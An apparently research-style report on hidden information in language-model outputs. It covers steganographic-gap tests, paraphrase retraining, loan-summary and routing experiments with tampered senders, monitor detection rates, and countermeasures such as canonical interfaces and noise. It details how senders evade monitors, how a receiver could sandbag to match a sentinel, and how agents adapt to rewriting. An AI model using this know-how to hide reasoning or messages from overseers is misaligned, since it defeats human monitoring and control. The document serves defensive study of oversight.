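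The coin task provides a more realistic test, because the models produced the coded reasoning themselves. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour, to train the two versions with codewords and a third that reasoned in plain words. They then compared versions in pairs:

| Codewords the receiver uses | Codewords the sentinel uses | Receiver's gain | Normalised gap |
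|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Two of the same four | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Four | None | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Two | None | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| None | None | 0.35 | 0.01 |

The sentinel faces two unfamiliar codewords in both the first and third rows, yet the gaps are very different. One likely reason is that the sentinel in the first row can already read half the code and use the familiar words to follow the rest. Anwar and colleagues conclude that overseers should measure how much a sentinel understands, not just count the codewords it lacks.

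Codewords may not explain all of the larger gaps. The plain version gained only 0.35 from its own reasoning. If it could never gain more than that from any reasoning, even a perfectly legible text would leave a normalised gap of about 0.33 when the receiver gained 0.52. The measured gap of 0.92 is far higher, so the codewords must account for much of it. But the 0.29 in the first row would be hard to interpret if the sentinel had a similar limit.

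### The answer depends on the question and the sentinel

The same text can have a gap of nearly zero for one question and a large gap for another. The researchers inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some of the reasoning, then scrambled the words as before but left the digits alone. The sentinel could still predict the answers about as well as the receiver, because the digits were enough. It became much worse at telling which texts contained the remarks. An overseer who measured the gap only for the answers would have concluded that the text hid nothing.

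They therefore suggest asking a set of questions based on specific threats. The overseer might also be able to run a version that needs no right answers, by giving both readers the message and many different prompts, then looking for systematic differences in their responses. The overseer would still have to separate differences caused by hidden information from ordinary differences in style and ability.

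A sentinel can narrow the gap by thinking for longer. The researchers gave two sentinel models of different sizes the reasoning with two codewords, and extended the models' own reasoning by repeatedly adding the word "Wait" to it. The gap shrank as the models thought for longer. Extra thinking might also help a sentinel solve the coin puzzle without decoding the codewords, so the researchers had another model check how often each sentinel explicitly worked out what the codewords meant. This happened more often with more thinking, which supports the idea that the sentinels were breaking the code.

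The result is encouraging for simple codes that stay the same from one message to the next. It would not apply to messages scrambled with a new random key each time, because the text alone does not contain enough information to decode them. A gap that shrinks with more thinking time is a sign that the code is breakable. If the gap stays the same, the code could be strong, or the readers could have a persistent difference in ability.

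Anwar and colleagues suggest that people could serve as the sentinel, instead of a language model, if the aim is to keep text understandable to human overseers. The gap would then measure useful information that people cannot get from the text, even if every capable language model can.

### When an overseer can use the test

The overseer must be able to intercept a message and give it separately to both readers. This is easy with a model's written reasoning, because the overseer controls the model, which is both sender and receiver. It is harder when an assistant on a user's device writes to an agent run by another company, because the overseer would need a copy of that agent, including any key or private context it uses to interpret messages.

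Observing the receiver's response must also be safe. If the response is text, the overseer can read it, and the overseer can often run software in an isolated environment. But if a receiver acts on a message by making an irreversible payment, the overseer can't test it on the real payment system.

Finally, the hidden information has to affect the receiver's behaviour during the test. A receiver that learns a password today but uses it only next month will show no gap today, unless the overseer asks about the password directly. The researchers consider all these conditions met for a single round of written reasoning, where the answer follows immediately. Agents that keep information for weeks are less likely to meet this last condition.

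Even when the conditions hold, the overseer may need a large number of questions. The raw gap combines four measured accuracies, one for each reader with and without the message. If each accuracy is measured on n independent questions, the standard error of the gap is at most 1/√n. With 400 questions, that is 5 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points is at least three standard errors above zero. If the sender used its code in only one message in ten, the average gap would fall to 1.5 points, and detecting it with the same confidence would take 40,000 questions.

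### How the gap can mislead

A receiver and a sentinel can gain different amounts from the same text, even when it contains no hidden code, because they start from different levels of performance. When the sentinel was a much smaller Qwen model, the gap was negative at low levels of scrambling because the smaller model could do less without the reasoning and so had more to gain from it. The gap was also negative in one test with loan summaries.

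Suppose a receiver solves 60% of problems alone and 90% with the message, a gain of 30 points. A weak sentinel solves 20% alone and 85% with the message, a gain of 65 points. The gap, which is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's, is −35 points. If the sender then used a code that cut the sentinel's gain to 30 points, the gap would be zero. The overseer would see no sign of the code, even though it had cut the sentinel's gain by more than half.

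A sentinel that is too good at the task causes the opposite error. If it solves 88% of the problems alone and 92% with the message, it gains only 4 points, and the normalised gap is 0.87 even though the text hides nothing. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing sentinels of different ability, and treat a gap that persists with very capable ones as stronger evidence of hidden information. That advice is safest for questions that neither reader can answer without the message, such as the value of a random private fact, because both readers then start from the same level.

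Poor prompting can distort the gap too. The gap will look too large if the overseer doesn't bring out the sentinel's full ability, and too small if it doesn't bring out the receiver's. Fine-tuning each reader on the task or taking the best of several attempts can reduce these errors.

The receiver could also give wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To close the gap in the 0.52 and 0.37 example, it would have to get 15 more questions in every hundred wrong. Ignoring the message completely would look suspicious, so the receiver has to estimate how well the sentinel will do and match it. The overseer can make this harder by keeping the sentinel secret or using several. If one sentinel gains 0.37 and another gains 0.04, a receiver that lowered its gain to 0.37 would close the gap with the first but not the second. Models that can tell when someone is testing them are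 still a serious problem for this method, as they are for other tests of behaviour.

### Whether the gap can be given in bits

The gap is a number of bits when scoring is logarithmic, but the experiments used accuracy, which has no general conversion to bits. A conversion would not make sense in the coin task, because both readers saw the description of the flips. That description already determines the answer, so the reasoning contained no additional Shannon information about it. The receiver gained 52 points because the reasoning already contained the steps of following the coin.

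For a private fact that neither reader otherwise knows, accuracy does imply a lower limit on the number of bits, as it did for concept scores. In the sign-off example, this limit is 0.35 bits, which is valid but loose. The test cannot set an upper limit on everything a message hides, because the message may also carry information about facts that the overseer did not ask about or that the receiver chose not to use.

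Mutual information is also limited, because it counts a private code as fully as plain words. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning has high mutual information with its output. In principle, a code that only the model could read would satisfy this reward, so a high reward would not prove that the reasoning hides nothing. In their experiments, however, the training made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative to overseers. In other models, it helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

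### Retraining a model on paraphrases

Another approach, which Roger described on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2025, tests whether a model's success depends on the exact wording of its reasoning. It is meant to find codes that the model learned during reinforcement learning. The overseer collects reasoning that led to correct answers and has another language model paraphrase it. The overseer then takes two copies of the model from before reinforcement learning, trains one on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrases, and compares them on new problems. If the copy trained on paraphrases does equally well, the original wording was apparently not essential.

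According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic used this test in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By that April, Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to have publicly reported tests meant to rule out encoded reasoning. The test works without a sentinel or a known distribution of honest text. It can also detect a code in the wording that is statistically indistinguishable from normal writing, if the paraphraser destroys the code.

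Both possible results have other explanations, as Roger also acknowledged. If the two copies perform equally well, the code may have survived the paraphrasing. This is especially likely when the code is in the content, for example in which of two valid approaches the model tries first, because a faithful paraphrase has to preserve that choice. Alternatively, the copy trained on the original reasoning may have seen too few examples to learn the code.

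If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have left out real steps in the argument, or the paraphrased style may be harder to learn from. Asking for more thorough rewriting removes more codes but risks more damage to the content. Anwar and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments with loan summaries.

A positive result on the gap test shows that one reader can use something that another cannot, but the overseer still has to rule out differences in ability. In the retraining test, equal performance shows that models can learn to solve those problems from the paraphrases. This makes codes that affect only wording less of a concern, but the original reasoning could still have contained hidden information. A code for an unrelated private fact could go unnoticed, for example, because the test measures only success on the original kind of problem. The test's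 result is a difference in accuracy between two newly trained models, which cannot be converted into bits per message.

### Testing for the ability to hide reasoning

A model might also be able to hide its reasoning even if it hasn't done so in any message the overseer has examined. This ability would undermine the monitoring of written reasoning. In *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (December 2026), Shiromani aims to detect the ability using transfer learning effects, which are changes in how well a model performs one task, or how quickly it learns that task, after training on another.

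Convincing evidence that a model cannot hide information would be broader than a zero gap on a sample of messages, because it would also cover messages the model has not yet written. Evidence that a model can hide information would be a reason to examine its messages more closely, but it would not show that the model ever hides any, or how many bits it could hide in each message. An overseer would still have to check the software around the model, which can hide information even if the model cannot, as in the routing experiment.

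## Hidden information measured in language models' summaries and short messages

Most experiments with hidden messages in text report how often the receiver recovers the secret. As with concept scores, these rates imply a minimum number of bits that the text carries about the secret. For a secret with two equally likely values, the minimum is 1 − h(e), where e is the receiver's error rate and h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e.

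In Pandey and colleagues' routing experiment, the sender that preserved the distribution of messages conveyed its private bit correctly in 97.7% of rounds. The error rate is therefore 0.023. Since h(0.023) is 0.16, each message carried at least 0.84 bits. If the receiver mistakes "yes" for "no" as often as "no" for "yes", its guesses carry exactly 0.84 bits.

A message can carry more information than the receiver's answers do. Suppose 95.4% of messages make the private fact clear and the other 4.6% reveal nothing about it, so the receiver tosses a coin. The receiver will again be right 97.7% of the time, but the messages carry 0.954 bits on average because the receiver knows which of its answers were coin tosses.

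| Recovery rate for a balanced yes-or-no secret | Minimum bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 97.7% | 0.84 |
| 100% | 1 |

Raising the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 60% adds only 0.03 bits, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.47. Accuracy below 50% also counts as a leak. A receiver that is right 25% of the time has as much information as one right 75% of the time, because anyone who notices the pattern can reverse its answers.

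### Success rates, bits per message and bits per token

The same routing result can be expressed as a 97.7% success rate, as 0.84 bits per message, or as at least 0.009 bits per token, since messages were at most 96 tokens long. The per-token figure is small mainly because the sender had only one bit to send.

Measuring how much hidden information gets through requires the size of the secret as well as the success rate. A sender that delivers a random 32-bit string intact half the time passes at least 15 bits per attempt, even if the receiver can't tell which attempts failed. That is far more than the one bit per attempt passed by a sender that always delivers a single yes-or-no fact, though the second sender's success rate is twice as high.

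The number of bits hidden per token depends on what the method is designed to do and on how the model generates text. *STEAD* (2026) describes a method whose hidden data is meant to survive changes to the text. It carries 84 bits per 1,000 tokens, or about 4 bits in a 50-token summary, which is about 1% of the text's entropy of 7.78 bits per token. The model trained for high capacity in an earlier example hid about 90 bits in a summary of that length, but its designers were not trying to protect the data against editing. When *STEAD*'s model can choose only from its more likely tokens, the entropy falls to 4.20 bits per token and the hidden rate to 33 bits per 1,000 tokens. None of these rates measures how often an ordinary model would hide information.

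### Loan summaries that any reader can decode

Anwar and colleagues ran two experiments in which a model's summaries of loan applications revealed more than they stated. In the first, they trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B to summarise an application and then predict the lender's decision from the summary alone. In the biased data, the lender rejected every English applicant and accepted every Welsh one, while the sensible rule of accepting applicants whose income exceeds their expenses matched the decision only 70% of the time. Training penalised any mention of nationality but rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones. The trained model reached about 90% accuracy, so its summaries must have conveyed more than the applicants' finances.

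The researchers then measured the steganographic gap, with the trained model as the receiver and the original model as the sentinel. Both saw the application with the nationality removed. When they also saw the summary, both predicted the decision with 88% accuracy. The summary improved the receiver's accuracy by 11 percentage points and the sentinel's by 22, because the sentinel did worse without it. The gap was not positive, since any capable reader can tell that a gloomy summary points to a rejection.

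The summary didn't improve either model's accuracy at identifying the applicant's nationality, which was 44% for one model and 46% for the other. Yet the lender's decision depended entirely on nationality, so a reader who knew about the bias could have predicted the decision and inferred the nationality from it. If the two groups were equally common, the application and summary together would have given that reader at least 0.47 bits of information about nationality. The models' lack of improvement therefore doesn't show that the summary kept nationality private.

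Anwar and colleagues saw only a tone that anyone could interpret, but the signal might have become private with more training. Farquhar and colleagues, who devised the original version of this task, found that their model first used such a tone and, after much longer training, switched to a code that gave it an advantage over an untrained reader.

### Loan summaries with a private code

In the second experiment, they fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to signal nationality in six ways. Two used the layout of the summary, two its wording and two its content. The model learned each signal from examples that already contained it, and also learned to predict the decision from such summaries. The sentinel learned to predict decisions from 1,500 ordinary summaries. It was right 68% of the time on new ones, close to the 70% possible from the finances.

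For each signal, the researchers tested 1,000 summaries. The trained receiver was always right, and beat the sentinel by 27 to 52 percentage points. They also had another model paraphrase the summaries, once lightly and once heavily, to see whether the receiver could still read them:

| Signal | Receiver's lead over the sentinel, in points | Receiver's accuracy after light paraphrasing | After heavy paraphrasing |
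|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, first | 52 | 100% | 61% |
| Layout, second | 34 | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, first | 28 | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, second | 27 | 50% | 52% |
| Content, first | 48 | 100% | 95% |
| Content, second | 28 | 100% | 100% |

All six signals carried about the same amount of hidden information, even though the leads differ. Knowing the finances leaves h(0.3), or about 0.88 bits, of uncertainty about the decision, and each signal removed all of it. The larger leads arose because the sentinel did worse than it should have done using the finances alone.

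On the first layout signal, the sentinel was right only 48% of the time because the summaries looked unlike those it had learned from. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%, which cut the receiver's lead from 52 points to about 35. Rewriting did not help with the first content signal, because those summaries contained invented concerns about some applicants, which misled the sentinel but which the receiver had learned to ignore. Anwar and colleagues therefore consider the receiver's lead on that signal a real difference in how well the two readers decide, although the receiver learned no more about nationality from it than from the other signals.

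Light and heavy paraphrasing left both content signals almost unchanged, so the retraining test that Anthropic uses would not have detected them. Light paraphrasing reduced only one of the six signals to chance level.

Heavy paraphrasing disrupted more of the signals but also damaged the content. A model compared 600 of the heavily paraphrased summaries with their originals and judged that 16% had lost or changed relevant content. In one case, annual expenses became monthly expenses with the same figure. Some of the first wording signal still survived. The receiver was right 38% of the time, which is well below chance, so reversing its answers would make it right 62% of the time.

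All six signals came from deliberate training on clear examples. A code that a model developed on its own might be less consistent and easier for a paraphraser to destroy.

### The routing messages as a monitor sees them

In the routing experiment, the first tampered sender's perfect record over 8,192 rounds implies that it passed at least 0.995 bits of hidden information per message, at 95% confidence. An overseer who watched only task performance would have had no reason to suspect it, because routing accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points, little more than the 0.2-point difference between two runs of the honest sender.

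Pandey and colleagues tried several monitors. They set each one's alarm threshold on separate honest messages, aiming for 5% false alarms. The last two columns give the AUC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random tampered item above a random honest one:

| What the monitor uses | Messages judged together | False alarms | Tampered items caught | AUC, first sender | AUC, distribution-preserving sender |
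|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the text | 1 | 3.9% | 4.1% | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Patterns of characters | 1 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| How improbable the text is | 1 | 14.1% | 14.3% | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| The first sender's method | 1 | 4.0% | 8.3% | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| The first sender's method | 16 | 1.6% | 56.3% | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| The code and the true private bit | 16 | 2.9% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

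Even the monitor with access to the first sender's method was of little practical use on a single message. Its AUC was 0.645, and it caught 8 in 100 tampered messages while wrongly flagging 4 in 100 honest ones. With 16 messages, it still missed 44% of tampered sets at the chosen threshold. Giving it the correct route for each incident made no difference, because almost every message already stated the route.

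The same monitor had an AUC of 0.540 over 16 messages against the distribution-preserving sender, which is within the range of chance given only 64 sets from each sender. This sender routed incidents as accurately as the honest one, so the main drawback of avoiding detection was that the hidden information fell from at least 0.995 bits per message to as low as 0.84.

These monitors had advantages that a deployed one would lack. They could calculate how likely the honest model was to write each message given each of the 64 records in the test, and they had the model's exact tokens as well as the finished text. The experiment also covered only one small model and one artificial task, so the detection rates may not apply elsewhere.

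### Why discreet honest agents make tampering harder to detect

The code labeled each possible message "yes" or "no", and the first sender tried to use only messages whose label matched the private bit. The honest model could have written every tampered message. The informed monitor succeeded against this sender because honest messages already revealed something about the private bit.

Suppose 20% of honest messages openly reveal the fact and the rest reveal nothing about it. The code doesn't depend on meaning, so half of the revealing messages, or 10% of the total, have a code value that contradicts their text. An honest sender writes these contradictory messages, but the tampered sender almost never does. Instead, it sends about twice as many revealing messages whose text and code agree. The total variation distance between the two senders is therefore about 0.10. If honest messages never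 revealed the fact, there would be no contradictions to avoid, and the two senders would use every message equally often.

Pandey and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the private fact is equally likely to be true or false for every task, and that the two code values are equally common among the honest messages for every record. Under these assumptions, the total variation between tampered and honest messages is c × E|P(fact | message) − ½|. E is the average over honest messages, and P is the probability that someone who knows the task and has read the message would assign to the fact being true. c depends on the sender's design and was 0.99998 in the experiment. In the example, a revealing message moves P from ½ to 0 or 1, so the average shift is 0.2 × ½, or 0.10.

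The honest model had instructions not to disclose the administrative details, but 18.8% of its messages stated at least one. Those statements could account for a total variation of at most 0.094. The measured total variation was 0.189, so about half or more came from subtler hints. A total variation of V limits the AUC for single messages to ½ + V − V²/2, which is 0.671 here. The informed monitor reached 0.645, so better methods of judging messages one at a time could not have improved it much.

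The theorem also gives the approximate number of messages a monitor needs, which is inversely proportional to the square of the hints' strength. If every honest message let a reader guess the fact with 60% accuracy, the monitor would need on the order of 25 messages. At 55% accuracy, it would need on the order of 100.

An overseer therefore faces a trade-off. When the researchers asked the honest model to include the administrative details, its messages carried an estimated 0.74 bits about the private fact. Telling it to leave them out reduced this to 0.26 bits, which is better for privacy but leaves an informed monitor less evidence of tampering. Overseers should not expect this kind of monitoring to improve as agents become more careful, though it would make no sense to have honest agents leak more just to expose dishonest ones.

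Larger models also reveal things they are told to keep secret, without using any code. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret word in their instructions and had them write stories, and a guesser then chose between two options. When models were told not to mention or hint at the word, the guesser was right 79% of the time for Llama 4 Maverick, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 42% for GPT-5.4, which is slightly below chance.

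A stronger instruction to avoid everything associated with the word lowered the guesser's accuracy to 25% for Opus 4.6 and 9% for GPT-5.4. Reversing the guesses for GPT-5.4 would make them right 91% of the time, because the effort to avoid the subject had become a clue. That accuracy corresponds to at least 0.57 bits about the choice, compared with 0.02 bits under the milder instruction. Telling the guesser to look for conspicuous absences raised its accuracy to 60% for Opus 4.6 but only to 43% for GPT-5.4, where it still did not use the clue well.

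### What models can hide when asked

In the loan and routing experiments, researchers trained the models or tampered with their software. Other studies simply ask a model to hide something. In a 2024 study by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 passed a secret in up to 26% of attempts, according to *NEST* (Karpov, 2026). In 2025, Karpov and three colleagues got models to pass messages of up to 32 bits, but only when sender and receiver had coordinated beforehand. They tried and failed to get Llama-8B to develop a code through reinforcement learning. That same year, Zolkowski and colleagues tested models that do not reason at length before answering. They found evidence that these models could pass messages when prompted, but less evidence that they could conceal their reasoning.

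Karpov tested these two abilities separately in newer models. In the harder test, a model had to solve a problem secretly while appearing only to answer an unrelated question. The test covered Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini on up to four kinds of problem. An attempt succeeded only if the hidden answer was correct and a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not notice it. The model also had to fail the same problem when it answered immediately and when it first wrote 400 full stops, a check on whether extra time alone was enough.

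No model succeeded on more than 11% of any kind of problem, and most rates were zero. With open reasoning, the models solved at least 92% of the problems in 17 of the 18 combinations tested. Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems after writing full stops that it did not solve by hidden reasoning, and it solved none by hidden reasoning that it did not also solve after writing full stops.

Hiding a sequence of digits that the model already had was easier. Of the 34 models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 did best on four-digit sequences, getting 92% of the numbers and 54% of the full sequences correct. Its share of correct numbers fell to 79% for eight digits and 29% for 16. When every hidden number had a single digit, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Opus 4.5's replies, even though 97% of those numbers were correct.

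These rates can't be converted to bits by counting digits, because the numbers always rose or fell in equal steps. Opus 4.5 got every sequence of eight single digits right, but only six such sequences exist, three rising and three falling, so identifying one takes less than 2.6 bits. The model might convey more per reply if the digits were random, since eight random digits hold more than 26 bits.

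Newer Claude models were better at hiding digits. The average share of correct numbers rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 45% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Opus 4.5, and from 9% for Haiku 3 to 20% for Haiku 4.5. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 scored 31%, and the newer GPT-5 models scored lower because they refused more often. GPT-5.2 partly complied in 6 of 644 trials despite refusing. Claude Opus 4.7 also refused in a preliminary test, and Karpov left it out of the hidden-reasoning test. A low score may therefore mean that a model refused rather than that it couldn't hide the digits, and an overseer worried about a tampered model can't rely on it to refuse.

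Karpov concludes that overseers do not yet need to monitor for hidden reasoning that prompts can produce. This conclusion is reasonable for the five models in the harder test, but the evidence comes only from prompting, so it doesn't cover methods that models might devise themselves or models trained to hide their reasoning. Newer models have also appeared since.

### Separating the ability to hide from the ability to read

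A failed transmission does not show whether the sender or the receiver was at fault. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem using three models. The models wrote 7,200 replies to ordinary requests, with instructions to hide a short phrase in each, and each model then tried to recover the phrases from its own replies. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded with 2,140 of its 2,400 replies (89%), compared with 59% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 53% for GPT-5.4-mini.

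The phrases had up to 20 characters, which could take more than 90 bits to specify. But they came from a list of only 412 different phrases that Zolkowski and colleagues had used, so each reply conveyed at most 8.7 bits to someone who knew the list.

To judge the senders separately, the researchers wrote a program that was given the phrase and tried a fixed set of methods for extracting it from the reply. The program found the phrase in 168 replies where the model had failed to read it, while models recovered 946 phrases that the program could not find. The researchers then added methods for patterns that their instructions had not specified and checked the same replies again. The share of Gemini's replies with a detectable phrase rose from 43% to 71%, which moved Gemini from last place to first. An overseer who checks only for expected codes can therefore seriously misjudge which model hides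 the most.

Measured leakage depends just as much on which model reads the replies. The three models tried to recover hidden phrases from the same 158 replies, 153 of them written by Gemini. Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. On another set of 72 replies, instructions on how to extract the hidden text raised Claude's score from 5 to 57. Testing only Claude without those instructions would have greatly underestimated the leakage.

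Gemini may recover a phrase even when some of its letters don't get through. The researchers edited 58 replies so that the hidden phrase changed by one letter. Gemini returned the original phrase 44 times and the altered one only four times. Perhaps it inferred the most plausible phrase from incomplete evidence, as a person might read a word with a missing letter. When the researchers replaced the whole phrase, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was using the hidden text and not just guessing from the request.

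### What training adds

Prompting may understate what a model can learn. *StegoBench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether models can learn from examples to use 18 known methods of hiding data in text. Training worked best for methods that depend on local word choices. For the two best methods, the receiver got between 0.2% and 3.2% of hidden bits wrong. If errors are symmetric and independent, each hidden bit conveys between 0.80 and 0.98 bits of information, but the error rates don't measure how many hidden bits fit in a message. Methods that required controlling a text's structure or overall statistics were much less reliable, and some collapsed during training. Small and medium-sized models often did as well as larger ones on the methods they could learn, so an overseer should not assume that a small model is safe.

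In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on between 2,000 and 6,000 examples of disguised reasoning about programs with a hidden backdoor, then tested which models could extract the secret input that activated it. The steganographic gap between the trained model and every sentinel again widened with more examples. The gap was smaller for sentinels based on the original GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5, so the most advanced model available is not always the best sentinel. The researchers suggest that models from one family may be better at reading each other's codes, or that stricter safeguards may hold back the newer models.

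Language models can pass hidden information without being told to hide it. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents passed an average of at least 1.89 bits of a two-bit secret through summaries that a monitor had approved.

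## Restricting or rewriting the message

An active monitor can reduce hidden information by restricting which messages reach the receiver or by rewriting them. Restriction sets an upper limit on how much any sender can leak. The effect of rewriting usually depends on where in the message the sender hides the information.

### Menus, rounding and rate limits

A restriction replaces the sender's message with one of K permitted outputs, which lowers the counting limit to log₂ K bits. If an overseer replaces a free-form 50-token summary with a choice among four prepared ones, the limit falls from 830 bits to 2. The receiver then can't learn anything that the four summaries leave out. A longer list covers more and raises the limit slowly, to 4 bits for 16 options and 10 bits for 1,024.

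Rounding does the same for scores. A score from 0 to 1 carries up to 6.66 bits with two decimals and 3.46 bits with one, though rounding to one decimal can change the score by up to 0.05. If the receiver only needs to know whether the score is above 0.8, the monitor can make the comparison and send only the answer. The answer carries at most 1 bit and changes none of the receiver's decisions. Yes-or-no concept scores use the same idea, and in the tests described earlier they usually leaked far less than exact scores. Rounding limits how much information a score can carry, but a tampered sender can still report a score above 0.8 when the true score is 0.79.

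Length limits on free text are weaker, because the model still chooses each remaining token from many options. Cutting summaries from 50 tokens to 20 lowers the maximum they can carry only from 830 bits to 332. If a model hides 1.8 bits per token, the hidden total falls from 90 bits to 36.

Rate limits work best for secrets that expire. Suppose a sender may choose one of four summaries each day, and the overseer replaces a 128-bit encryption key every 30 days. The summaries can leak at most 60 bits about any one key, so the receiver's chance of guessing it is at most 1 in 2⁶⁸. A diagnosis doesn't expire, so a rate limit can only delay its disclosure. If one bit is enough to do the harm that Schroeder de Witt describes, the limit may not even delay that harm.

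### One text for each task

Many messages can mean the same thing to the receiver. A canonical interface replaces each of them with the same standard text, so the sender's choice among them never reaches the receiver.

Pandey and colleagues tested such an interface in their routing experiment. The receiver was a simple program that read two lines of each message, one naming the kind of fault and the other its severity. Each line had four possible values, so together they determined one of 16 routes. The interface read the same two lines, discarded everything else, and produced a fixed text for the route. If it found no valid route, it produced a fixed rejection, so there were 17 possible outputs. The interface needed no access to the private records.

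The receiver reads each standard text exactly as it would have read the original, so every decision stays the same, including the wrong ones. This held in all 57,344 comparisons. But recovery of the private bit fell from 100% to 49.95%, no better than guessing. The interface also removed administrative details that some honest messages contained despite instructions.

Failure of one code doesn't rule out a better one, so Pandey and colleagues also proved a limit for every code. Let R be the correct route, B the private bit, C the standard text and ε the share of incidents in which C differs from the text for the correct route. If B is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" on every route, then:

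I(B; C | R) ≤ 2ε

The tampered sender misrouted 115 of 8,192 incidents, so ε is 1.40% and the limit is 0.028 bits per message. Allowing for chance variation in the error count raises the limit to 0.033 bits at 95% confidence. At the observed error rate, no decoder can recover the bit correctly more than 51.4% of the time. These limits hold even if the sender and receiver share a key.

The limit depends on errors because a message that contains only the correct route can't hide anything. A sender willing to make mistakes can choose when to make them and hide information in the pattern.

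The factor of two comes from the worst case, in which the sender and receiver share a key that singles out 2.8% of incidents. In those incidents, the sender gives a wrong route if the private bit is "yes" and the right one if it is "no". Half of them, or 1.4% of all incidents, go to the wrong place. A receiver that also knows the correct routes learns one bit from each incident singled out, or 0.028 bits per message on average. To pass half a bit per message, a sender would have to misroute at least a quarter of all incidents.

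Small leaks about a fact that never changes can add up. At an error rate of 1.4%, each message can raise the receiver's chance of correctly guessing a yes-or-no fact by at most 1.4 percentage points. If both answers are equally likely at the start, the receiver needs at least 36 messages to be certain, so an overseer could prevent certainty by capping the number of messages at 35.

The guarantee also requires a reliable estimate of the error rate. An overseer needs the correct routes for a sample of incidents and must keep checking, because a sender could route carefully during a test and make deliberate mistakes later. Honest mistakes count towards the limit because the overseer can't tell them from deliberate ones. The honest sender misrouted 1.10% of incidents, so a more accurate model would improve both the routing and the guarantee.

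A private fact that is much more common on some routes than on others needs a different limit. Pandey and colleagues give a limit of h(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1) for all the administrative details together, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε and K is the number of outputs. For their test, this is 0.163 bits. Both limits apply to what the text reveals beyond the correct route. If nearly all of the most severe incidents come from one customer, the receiver can still infer something about the customer from the route itself.

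### Removing variation that the receiver does not need

The canonical interface applies an older idea from network security, the active warden. In 2003, Fisk and colleagues noted in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* that researchers had discussed active wardens for nearly two decades without publishing one that could stop hidden messages in transit. They examined how to build one into a firewall, which filters traffic entering or leaving a network. A Los Alamos National Laboratory page describes the aim as preserving open communication while stopping extraneous or ambiguous information.

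The central concept is minimal requisite fidelity, a level of accuracy that is good enough for users but destroys hidden communication. In the earlier example of a sentence ending in zero to seven spaces, a monitor that strips the spaces removes 3 bits without affecting any reader. Fisk and colleagues concentrated on internet protocols because protocol rules define what each part of a message means. A photograph has no such rules, so a monitor can't be sure which small differences between pixels a viewer might need.

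The routing interface works for the same reason that a warden for internet protocols does. The parser defines exactly which parts of the message matter, so the monitor can discard the rest. If a person also read the incident summaries, the interface would discard information useful to that person.

If a monitor removes only some of the unneeded variation, the sender can use the rest. *Adaptive Warden Strategy for Countering Network Covert Storage Channels* (2021) describes fixed rules as ineffective against parties that adapt, compared with rules that change periodically, and proposes choosing the rules according to the traffic. Language models can also adapt. Dineen and colleagues found that rewriting cut recovery from 98.8% to 45% for established pairs of agents, but that agents that faced rewriting from the start learned to communicate despite it. A sender gains much less by adapting to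 the routing interface, because the only variation left to exploit is its own errors.

### Rewriting as noise

A monitor that can't define exactly what the receiver needs can still disturb the message. In the simplest model, a sender hides binary digits in its choices and the monitor flips each digit with probability p. If the flips are independent and neither party can predict them, the capacity is 1 − h(p) bits per digit, where h is the coin entropy used above.

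If the monitor flips 10% of digits, the capacity falls by nearly half, to 0.53 bits per digit.

A sender can make its message more reliable by repeating each digit and letting the receiver take the majority:

| Digits flipped | Capacity per digit | Errors with one copy | Errors with three copies | Errors with 15 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 10% | 2.8% | 0.003% |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 25% | 15.6% | 1.7% |
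| 40% | 0.03 bits | 40% | 35.2% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 0 bits | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If 10% of the digits are flipped at random, a majority vote among three copies of a hidden digit is wrong only when at least two copies change, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. At three copies each, 100 positions can hold 33 hidden digits, about one of which will be wrong. More efficient error-correcting codes spread each hidden digit over many positions and, in long messages, can approach 53 hidden digits per 100 positions with almost no errors.

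An overseer who tests a single message can therefore overestimate how well noise blocks hidden information. When noise flips 40% of the digits, a receiver does only slightly better than guessing on one digit, but about 130 copies of that digit are enough for 99% accuracy. Limiting the number of messages makes noise much more effective because the sender can't repeat each digit as many times.

Noise also works better if the receiver can't tell where the monitor applied it. If the monitor visibly blanks out 10% of the digits, the receiver knows which ones are missing and the capacity is 0.9 bits per digit. If the monitor instead flips 10% of the digits without marking them, the capacity falls to 0.53 bits per digit.

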